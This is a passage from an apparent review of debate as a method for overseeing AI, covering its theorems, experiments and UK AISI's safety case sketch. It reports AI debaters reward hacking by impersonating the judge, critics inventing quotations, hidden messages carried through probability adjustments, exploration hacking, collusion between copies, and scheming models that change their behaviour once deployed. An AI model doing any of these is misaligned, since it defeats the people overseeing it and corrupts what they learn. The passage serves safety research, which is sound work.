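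To calculate the sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, such that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight over all subclaims that meets this condition. Suppose Alice's claim depends on what a majority of 99 papers found, and she says that 66 support it. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is about 3.9, and a random pick finds a false subclaim at least about 26% of the time. If Alice says that only 50 papers support her, a single error overturns the majority, so the sensitivity is 50, and she loses if the limit on sensitivity is any lower.

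Over d rounds, a false answer loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever Alice does. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate, so one loss is enough to reject an answer. About 190 debates catch a false answer with 95% probability, whereas checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final claims if Alice splits each claim into 99. Honesty is each debater's best strategy regardless of what the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

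The proof of 100 steps has a sensitivity of 100. If the agreed limit is 4, Alice loses even when the proof is sound. If the limit is 100, she may use the proof, but a single debate still has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding the flaw, as before. The new protocol is therefore a way to identify and reject delicate arguments, but it does not make them easier to check.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgement as a black box. Even if Bob is honest and helps the judge, the two together must look up on the order of ρᵈ human judgements. For the proof of 100 steps, being right 95% of the time takes at least 90 look-ups. Bob can do most of these himself by predicting what a person would say, which is how doubly-efficient debate needs so few real judgements, but he still has to make those predictions. Getting past this limit would require using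 something about how people reach their judgements, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that the classic methods for opening up a black box could be adapted to people.

In this protocol, Bob needs to know only how Alice's answers support her conclusion, not whether any of them is true. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove him altogether for some computations. According to Li and colleagues, the method works when the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or when those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. In the theory, then, a weak judge is sufficient more because the argument is sturdy than because the debaters compete.

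### Whether dangerous questions have sturdy arguments

Suppose Alice argues that an AI system is safe to run a power grid because it acts safely in each of 10,000 kinds of emergency. One false subclaim overturns that argument, so its sensitivity is 10,000. Many claims about safety have this form, such as that a program contains no back door or that no step of a plan is catastrophic. The theorems help least with these claims.

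Other safety arguments are much sturdier. If any one of three shut-off mechanisms would prevent a blackout, and Alice says all three work, she is wrong about the blackout only if all three fail. The sensitivity is then 1. Engineers could design systems so that the case for their safety takes this form. But everyone has to agree at the start that one working mechanism would be enough, and an AI system that wanted to cause a blackout might disable all three.

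Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest another possible solution in the 2025 paper. Perhaps all the important questions consist of mathematical claims, which are delicate but can be checked formally by a computer, and empirical claims, which rest on plenty of overlapping evidence. Debaters could then supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the empirical ones. They call this an optimistic hope. The claim that a new alignment method will work on a more capable system may be neither kind, because the evidence is scarce and nobody knows how to state the question formally.

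### When judges share a mistake

All these theorems assume that the judge's verdict on the final claim is correct. If people systematically misjudge that claim, even a debate that works perfectly will give their error as the correct answer. Averaging many verdicts, as in the 2023 protocol for noisy judgement, does not prevent this.

A dishonest debater can also steer towards such mistakes. If judges are wrong about 1% of questions, a randomly chosen question would rarely be one of them. But Alice chooses how to break up her claims, so she can look for a breakdown that ends at a question people get wrong. Irving and colleagues saw something similar in a small test in which debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge. The classifier's errors were fairly scattered when the pixels were random, but when a debater chose pixels to deceive it, the successful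 lies concentrated on the digits 8 and 9.

The 2018 paper discusses belief bias, the human tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems right. Its suggested remedies include taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, training judges, and identifying questions that people cannot judge reliably. Identifying those questions, if possible, would help most against a bias that the judges share.

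Researchers argued about this in a 2025 forum discussion of debate. A defender compared imperfect accounts of good reasoning to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works across a large range of cases. A critic replied that nobody can tell where that range ends for human judgement. The critic said that using Newton's laws to judge debates about physics could be disastrous, especially if adversaries looked for cases where the laws fail. The critic also worried that people easily accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them.

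The defender answered that physicists knew the speeds and distances at which they had tested Newton's laws long before they had a better theory. A debate might likewise establish that a question lies outside the tested range even when it cannot find the right answer. The judge would then leave the question open. People could not use all the knowledge in their AI systems, but they would avoid being misled. The defender was not confident about this, and added that this approach would fail if survival depended on having the better theory, for instance because rival AI systems already used it.

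That answer would turn a dangerous failure into a loss of usefulness if judges can recognise their own limits. Physicists can measure a speed and compare it with the speeds in past experiments, but we have no comparable scale for how far a moral question, or a claim about an unprecedented AI system, lies from the cases that people judge well. People also have to judge whether a question is out of range, and a debater can try to influence that judgement too.

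### Choosing among true claims

A debater can pursue a hidden aim by choosing which honest arguments to make, even when every verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues ask how far it can do this while still winning often enough.

They work this out for the 2023 protocol with noisy judgement. Alice's probabilities need only be close to the truth, because the judge overrules her only if the sampled verdicts differ from her probability by more than a set margin. With K = 1 the margin is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Alice can adjust every probability slightly up or down, depending on some fact unrelated to the question. Each adjustment reveals very little about that fact, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long debate can carry a message while every verdict remains correct.

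Holland and colleagues partly address this by letting the cross-examiner check for deviations that persist over several rounds, which gives the judge more work. This restricts the strategy they studied, but a transcript may still carry a hidden message. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list hidden information in subclaims as an unsolved problem for prover-estimator debate.

Holland and colleagues' proof concerns leaked information, but they also worry more broadly that a debater could select and order true claims to give the judge a false belief about something else. For example, a debater might correctly argue that a proposed experiment is useful while mentioning only the true facts that make the laboratory's security look adequate. The proof doesn't measure how well this would work on people, but it does show that a guarantee of correct verdicts doesn't cover everything else debaters do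 with their words.

### Learning to win honestly

Even if a winning honest strategy exists, training may not find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* models debaters who never see the true answers and do not know the judge's standard in advance, so they have to learn it from verdicts, one at a time.

In this model the usual reward can fail. Suppose Bob tries to minimise his losses against the best possible Alice. She would beat him every time, so all his strategies count as equally good, including not trying. In one of the paper's examples, Bob lets Alice win with a wrong answer, and because she keeps winning, she never tries the right one. This happens with a probability of at least 1 in 4. The paper proposes blaming Bob only for debates he could have won, which reduces the expected number of wrong answers in that example to at most 1.5.

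In another example, the remedy is not enough. Opposed debaters can be wrong half the time indefinitely, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standard make at most one mistake. The paper therefore recommends more research on cooperative training. But cooperation requires both debaters to argue in good faith, and developers turned to debate because they could not assume that. A model might also deliberately withhold the honest arguments that would win, a form of exploration hacking.

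Mistakes by the judge can do more damage here than in ordinary learning. Suppose debaters can learn a task from a perfect judge with at most d wrong answers. If the judge then gets k debates wrong, the number of wrong answers can grow in proportion to k × d. The paper constructs tasks on which no learner can avoid this, and describes a method for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. By contrast, a learner that sees the true labels, apart from k false ones, can keep its mistakes close to k over a long run. The constructed tasks are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the training of a language model. But they show that a judge who is wrong 1% of the time will not necessarily produce a model that is wrong about 1% of the time.

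The table applies each result to the question of whether an AI system is safe to run a power grid.

| Result | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Does the power-grid question meet the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with optimal play, by Irving and colleagues | A polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE | Debaters with unlimited computing power; optimal play; a judge program that fits the problem and never errs | No. No real debater or judge is like this |
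| Doubly-efficient debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues | The honest debater wins with feasible work, even against an unlimited opponent | Alice can write out the whole argument in steps that people judge correctly | Probably not. Nobody can write out such an argument about a complex AI system in future emergencies |
| Prover-estimator debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly | A stable argument whose every part the honest debater can answer; training that finds a good estimator | Partly. Overlapping safeguards can make the argument stable, but one wrong answer could still be catastrophic |
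| The sensitivity protocol, by Li and colleagues | Each debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ | An argument of low sensitivity whose every part the honest debater can answer; correct final judgements | Partly. Overlapping safeguards fit, but a list of emergencies that must all go well does not |
| The limit on all such protocols, by Li and colleagues | Bob and the judge need on the order of ρᵈ look-ups | Human judgement is a black box; the final claims are all different | Probably. The limit would then apply to any delicate argument about the grid |
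| Learning with a fallible judge, in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* | Cooperating debaters make at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average | A known set of possible judging standards; a finite d; debaters who cooperate | No. Nobody can list the possible standards, and a scheming model might not cooperate |

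## Check what the experiments show

The theorems assume that honest debaters find their best arguments and that judges are right about the final claim. Only experiments can show how closely real debaters and judges meet these assumptions. They are hard to design because people need debate most on questions that nobody can answer yet, where experimenters can't tell whether the judge was right.

Researchers work around this with a method called sandwiching. They pick questions that experts can answer, have a less knowledgeable judge decide the answers with help from an AI system, and see whether the judge does as well as the experts. If so, the same help might let experts exceed their own level, but no experiment of this kind can confirm this.

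Most experiments so far measure whether judges reach the right verdict after watching already trained models debate. If debate is used as a training signal, it matters more whether a model trained on those verdicts gives better answers. Michael, who ran several of the early experiments, pointed out in October 2024 that the field had good evidence only about the judges. Larger training experiments followed in 2026.

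### Debates about a hidden text

The early studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 to 8,000 words. Only the debaters have read the story. In most versions, they can show the judge quotations that software has checked against the text. Each debate is between two answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

The first results were discouraging. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a story to write arguments for a right and a wrong answer. Other people, who had not read the whole story, then chose between the answers. Neither one round of arguments nor a second round of counter-arguments made them more accurate, but showing them well-chosen passages from the story did.

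For an experiment published in 2023, Michael and his colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team. Human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent could have pointed to it. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not produce the same benefit.

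Debate worked better with stronger models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models wrote several versions of a speech and kept the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 60% without help. AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Debaters that won more often also led judges to the truth more often, which is encouraging for training that rewards winning.

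In the same study, consultancy showed the opposite trend, with more persuasive consultants making judges less accurate. Michael warns against reading much into this, because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge that believes 90% of its claims, true or false, will be right only half the time. To fix this, Arnesen, Rein and Michael first trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). They then trained a Llama model on pairs of its own speeches to prefer the ones that did better with the judge. As the model got better at beating its earlier versions, the judge became more accurate. Similar training for consultancy produced no significant gain in judge accuracy in any version they tested.

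In all these experiments, the debaters could quote a text that the judges didn't have, so we can't tell whether the competition exposed bad reasoning or the debaters simply supplied the relevant sentences. Parrish and colleagues' result with selected passages suggests that the sentences alone help judges a lot. The distinction matters because a superhuman AI system's advantage over its judge will usually be that it understands things the judge doesn't, even when the judge has all the documents.

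### Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study from Google DeepMind, extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on the reading tasks where the judge couldn't see the article, and a judge that could read the article did no worse without debate. On the other tasks, the benefit was small or absent.

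Whether debate looks successful therefore depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge is right 70% of the time alone, 60% after a consultancy and 70% after a debate. Debate beats consultancy by ten points, but only because the consultant misled the judge. That gap is relevant to whether debate is a better training signal than RLHF, since RLHF also exposes raters to one-sided persuasion. The relevant comparison for whether debate makes a judge more accurate is with the judge alone, and in this example there is no improvement.

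A consultant is also an artificially bad adviser if researchers force it to defend an answer it would never have given. The DeepMind team looked at cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In the corresponding debates, judges were somewhat less likely to accept a correct choice but much better at rejecting an incorrect one. Rejecting wrong answers is useful in a training signal, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

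*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when debate helps a judge that can see everything. It uses a format that Elasky and Nakasako introduced in a February 2026 forum post on coding debates. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Neither has to defend a position it thinks false. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

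The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from examples. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from adding a critic (points of macro-F1) |
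|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 |

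Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between the pairs to whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checks what the critic says. With gpt-oss, judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. They had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of examining the solution.

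Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic did not outperform the judge and the judge did not check the critic's claims, so we can't tell which condition mattered more. But a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals hardly ever changed a verdict. A commenter on the forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help. Elasky's team agreed that their format was not adversarial, since the critic is free to agree and both sides can win. The result is therefore good evidence that AI critics help judges, but weaker evidence that opponents competing to win will bring out the truth.

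### People and AI models as judges

Developers would have to use AI judges for most verdicts in training, but advocates of debate hope that people can stay in control of the standard for judging. Carro and colleagues tested human and AI judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate, and the researchers arranged for roughly half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

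People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, a change that could easily be due to chance. When people who had watched a debate answered a related question it had not covered, they were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

The increase after debates was statistically significant, but the tests compare each group with its own starting point. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of its gain could come from people giving up a wrong belief and then guessing. The published percentages are consistent with 53 correct judges out of 92 after a debate and 39 out of 80 after a consultancy. With those counts, if the two methods worked equally well, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in four. The experiment is encouraging evidence that people can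 change their minds, but it doesn't establish how much better debate is than consultancy.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this may have been chance. The small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that was not due to chance. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge lacks. Large models already knew most of these facts, while the smallest ones may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. People learned something new from the debates and could follow them.

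If that is right, experiments with weak AI judges may understate what people can gain from a debate about an unfamiliar subject. They could also overstate it, because an AI judge shares training data and habits of reasoning with the debaters, and a person facing a much more capable system does not. The human statements in this experiment were short and factual, and domain experts had not checked them, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would judge a long technical argument.

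The study also tested whether groups of judges correct each other. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for any human condition. Discussion after the debate added nothing. For AI judges, going from three to seven had no reliable effect on accuracy. On panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. On panels of different models, minority judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up correct ones. This fits the concern about systematic judge error, because adding copies of one judge only makes a shared mistake look better supported.

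Human judges' confidence gave some indication of their accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in the pooled sample. Only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. A developer could train on only these verdicts, but would then have no training signal for most questions, and a quarter of the remaining verdicts would be wrong.

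### Training models to win

Training puts far more pressure on a judge than a test with finished models does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured the effects of that pressure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

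In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge reads it. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who writes a critique. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results, except in a separate run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. That run showed the best result that could be expected from training.

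Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising during training while her accuracy fell, as skeptics of RLHF predict. She began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

Debate largely prevented accuracy from falling as training continued. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. That gain of about two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to accuracy staying near its peak. On a task with no answer key, developers would not know when to stop training, and with the baseline method they would probably train past the peak.

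The success depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length, so the team limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that without such measures judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training. The limit also rules out any critique that needs more than 150 words, and the most important flaws in a difficult argument may take longer to explain. This exploit was easy to notice, even without an answer key, because Bob was winning almost every debate. A subtler exploit might affect only some debates, and the developers of a real system would then have no obvious sign that the rules needed changing.

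Training did not make the critic honest either. The researchers instructed Bob in some runs to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, and in others to make the strongest case against Alice. He behaved the same way in both, rarely conceding and sometimes quibbling over the wording of a problem. In another test, they used the answer key to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether Alice's solution was right or wrong. He made slow progress, although a separate run showed that he could learn to recognise correct solutions. This is a concern for a method that relies on the truth being easier to defend, because a debater who can tell what is true may still be unable to convince a weak judge of it.

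When the team weakened the judge further by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, training without a critic failed sooner. Adding a critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from Alice helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. In these runs, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and without a rebuttal the judge was easily swayed. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference, but their critic had not been trained to win. An opponent may be most useful for exposing tricks that models learn during training.

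According to Kenton and colleagues, concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debate training improved a model's solutions to easier mathematics problems but made the judge's verdicts worse. The critic had learned to attack correct solutions so harshly that the judge rejected many of them. The model's accuracy can still rise because the judge remains somewhat more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one. But anyone who used the same judge to monitor the model would get less reliable verdicts than before the training.

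Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated moderate training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic helped on most tasks, but selecting better critiques barely helped. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, however, debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. Both results could be right if a fixed critic is adequate at first but stops working once the proposer learns to satisfy it. Gould and colleagues used few questions and applied less pressure than full training would, so their experiment may not have reached that point.

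Only one of these experiments tried a newer protocol from the theoretical work. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY questions and report that the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. They conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable in practice. That worry is reasonable, but their models had only a billion parameters, and the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Larger models might fail too, but results from models that struggle with the format are weak evidence about the protocol.

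None of these studies involved a model with a hidden goal. In the closest test, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and she learned to win by solving the problems correctly. They describe this as a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easy to unlearn, and Alice had no incentive to preserve it.

### How results change with the capability gap

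A method that works when the debaters are slightly better than the judge may fail when they are much better. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models this with the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. The paper treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and gives each a rating in that game that depends on its general capability. The rating is flat for models too weak to play, rises in a straight line with capability, and flattens again when further capability no longer helps.

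The researchers fitted these curves to four games that language models played: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding a back door in a program, and a war game. They then estimated how often nested oversight would succeed, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. With a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the back doors and 9.4% for the war game. Elasky and colleagues note in their summary of the study that debate did best at a given gap, and that success rates for all the games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

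A success rate of about half is much too low for a high-stakes setting. But these percentages depend on the rules of each game as well as the models. A designer can make a back door easier to find by requiring simpler code, just as Kenton and colleagues made their judge harder to exploit by limiting Bob to 150 words. The study is more useful for investigating how quickly a particular protocol gets worse than for forecasting whether oversight will succeed.

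Other evidence suggests that debate also needs some minimum gap between the debaters and the judge. The 2024 DeepMind study found that debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was the same model as the debaters and when the judge was much weaker. Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern among their AI judges. Debate doesn't help if the critic knows no more than the judge or if the judge can't follow the argument. The width of the range in which debate is useful matters most for existential risk, but nobody has measured it for people judging systems more capable than themselves.

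### What the tests leave out

In 2024, Michael listed what was still missing from debate research, and later work has only partly dealt with his list. He wanted evidence from more kinds of task, and experiments in which debate makes the trained model more truthful, not just its supervisor. He thought models at the time were not very good at judging or debating, so success would probably take a lot of human feedback and an investment comparable to what companies had put into RLHF. He also asked which verdict would still help the model improve when both answers in a debate are wrong, a question researchers had barely studied.

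The 2026 mathematics experiments address his point about training, but on problems with a definite answer, where a critic can often settle the matter by showing one faulty step. Nobody has published comparable results for research proposals or policy advice, and no large experiment has used human verdicts to train debaters. The question about two wrong answers matters most for research proposals and policy advice, because every available option may have serious faults.

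Another gap concerns obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flawed step. According to Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, follow-on experiments on scalable oversight have been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". The reading tasks could not reveal the problem because an honest debater who knows the story can look up the relevant sentence. Debates with 100-word turns leave little room for a 100-step argument. A critic that can solve a mathematics problem can usually find the error in someone else's solution.

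Even an experiment with suitable arguments would have to be large. In the earlier example of a false proof with 100 steps, a researcher would need about 300 debates for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw exposed even once. So the fact that obfuscation doesn't appear in the published results is no reason to think it has gone away. Irving says Barnes and her colleagues used a higher standard than some later studies for judging whether a protocol worked.

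Better experiments also need better questions. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that Elasky's team abandoned several sets of programming and mathematics problems because the answer keys were often wrong. On others, the models already scored as high as the accuracy of the answer keys allowed. Researchers need problems that are too hard for the judge, not yet easy for the debaters, and reliably marked. As models improve, fewer problems meet all these conditions, and those that do tend to be in mathematics and programming, where supervision is easiest.

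The table sorts the main studies by the features that determine how far their results apply to training a system more capable than its judges.

| Study | Judges | Did the judge lack a text? | Compared with | Pressure on debaters to win | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | Partly; they had not read all of it | Judges without arguments | None beyond instructions to human writers | No improvement |
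| The New York University debates, 2023 | People | Yes | Consultancy | Human debaters, no model training | Debate better by 10 points |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People and AI models | Yes | Judge alone; consultancy | Selection of persuasive speeches | Large gains |
| The DeepMind study, 2024 | AI models | Only on the reading tasks | Judge alone; consultancy | Little; prompted models | Better than consultancy; clear gains over the judge alone only with a hidden text |
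| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | An AI model | Yes | Consultancy | Training on the judge's preferences | Judge accuracy rose with debating skill |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | AI models | No | Consultancy with a freely chosen answer | None; the critic may agree | Gains for three of five pairs |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People and AI models | No, but the people were not experts | The judge's own earlier answer; consultancy | None; prompted models | People improved; AI judges mixed |
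| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | An AI model | No | Training without a critic | Full reinforcement learning | The trained model improved slightly and kept its gains |

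## Check whether a correct training signal gives a safe system

Suppose debate works as its proponents hope, and judges reward an AI system for correct answers even on work they could not check alone. A company that wants to use the system still has to show that the system is safe. The most detailed written argument that a system trained with debate would be safe is the safety case sketch that UK AISI published in May 2025.

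### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

The sketch is about a language model that an AI company uses internally for AI research, including alignment research. One copy of the model advises developers on what to investigate and how, but can't run code. Another copy does the research in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send this copy a question, let it work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre. UK AISI expects each run to replace one or two weeks of human work. The questions are technical, such as how an AI agent that operates a computer should store context, and don't involve value judgements. The system is more capable than people, but not extremely so.

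The main worry is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data, and the company then relies on false results. The sketch defines honesty simply as giving correct answers, and makes four claims:

1. Debate training has brought the agent close to the best strategy in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this strategy gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit while the company uses the agent.
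4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The copy that advises developers needs a separate safety argument, because it could manipulate or blackmail them. Someone also has to show that the two copies can't secretly work together.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that research on AI safety cases has tended to justify a system after it is built, whereas engineers in other dangerous industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, which specifies how to train the agent and build the datacentre. But the sketch lists three dangers (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the datacentre) and develops the argument only for sabotaged research.

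### Whether training has found the best strategy

A developer would start with a proof that models of realistic size can play the best strategy, then show that further training hardly raises the rewards. But rewards can also level off when training gets stuck on a mediocre strategy, and UK AISI had no good evidence that this wouldn't happen. It had only weak evidence that training could find the best strategy in a realistic time, because the known fast methods apply to much simpler games.

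A commenter on UK AISI's forum post doubted that rewards would ever level off and expected debaters to keep improving with more training. In that case, developers would need another way to tell when the debaters are good enough to bring out what the model knows.

The sketch also assumes that the agent can't manipulate its own training by predicting how each reward will change it. That seems reasonable for a system that is not extremely superhuman, but the argument may not apply to one that is.

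### Exploration hacking

If Bob knows a decisive reply to Alice but never uses it, he looks the same as if he had no better reply. UK AISI guesses that exploration hacking is the main way training could settle on the wrong strategy, but calls this "mostly a hunch".

The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't giving up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. With that guarantee and a trustworthy reward, developers would only have to show that the model is really trying to win, without having to define scheming or search for it.

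In 2025 the authors did not know how to get this guarantee, but they had some ideas. One is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that training had not missed a better strategy for Bob. But if Bob is deliberately withholding an argument, he could keep doing so during the extra training. Another is to take many answers from a model that developers already trust and use the best of them to estimate how good the stronger model's answers should be at minimum. If the trusted model is much weaker, this minimum will be too low to reveal much. The authors expect to need new methods for examining a model's internal workings. They also suggest deliberately building models that practise exploration hacking, so researchers can test countermeasures on them.

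The forum commenter argued that this requirement contains most of the alignment problem. Suppose a model has learned a password that a judge could easily check. Stating it would win the debate, but random trial and error would almost never produce it, so training can't extract it from a model that withholds it. A general guarantee would have to ensure that the model reveals any information it has that people could verify. The commenter thought this was almost as hard as aligning the model, but that practical measures were very feasible for some cases at some levels of capability.

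That concession may be enough for the limited system in the sketch. But the developer would need evidence that the measures still work on the particular model in the datacentre, and a model that successfully hides a strategy shows no sign of failure.

### Collusion between copies

Since one model plays both debaters, the two copies might collude by not pointing out each other's flaws. In a reply on UK AISI's post, one author argued that a debater who keeps quiet about a flaw gives up the reward for pointing it out, so evidence that no such rewards remain unclaimed would also be evidence against collusion. This defence therefore depends on the same exploration guarantee that nobody yet knew how to provide.

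The debaters might also collude with the judge, because most of the verdicts come from a model imitating human judges. The author admitted that the sketch does little to prevent this. One hope is that the judge can be much less capable than the debaters, so that it can't manage exploration hacking. But a weaker judge is easier to fool, as Kenton and colleagues found in their mathematics experiment.

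### What the judges must get right

Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the sketch compares them with the answers an imaginary procedure would give. That procedure would write out every possible argument and counterargument on a question and ask a judge about every branch, which would take far too much work to do in practice. The developer first has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers with less work, and obfuscated arguments are an obstacle to that proof. The developer then has to argue that the full procedure would find the truth.

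A correct training signal might not give a safe system. A good researcher may be unable to defend step by step their sense of which project will succeed, so debate could fail to support a true claim. UK AISI worries more about false claims that look sound in every part. A debater might call a system "robust" in one subclaim because it tolerates random errors, and in the next because it resists deliberate attacks. A judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice the switch. Cross-examination can catch it, but UK AISI had in mind prover-estimator debate, which does not include cross-examination.

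The authors expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. People can be systematically wrong, and the model that imitates them can misrepresent their judgement, by accident or because it is scheming. Researchers could measure human errors by running trial debates in mathematics, where the answers are known. But how people judge proofs may be a poor guide to how they judge research plans. Where the answers are not known, testers can look only for biases they already know about. Nobody has established how much systematic error by judges would be acceptable.

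A commenter reasonably asked why developers need debate if people can provide good input. One author replied that people can often evaluate a criticism they could never have thought of, and that they judge only one small subclaim, which the debaters find for them. "Good human input" therefore means being right about these final subclaims, not about the whole research paper.

Another commenter on UK AISI's post expected superhuman debaters to compete to manipulate the judge instead of explaining subtle truths. The author was unsure too, but thought the recursive format would help, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and can't hide it among many other claims. This works only against tricks that the judge can recognise once the opponent exposes them.

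### Training that continues during use

A scheming model can argue honestly throughout training and change its behaviour once the company relies on it, even if every reward was correct.

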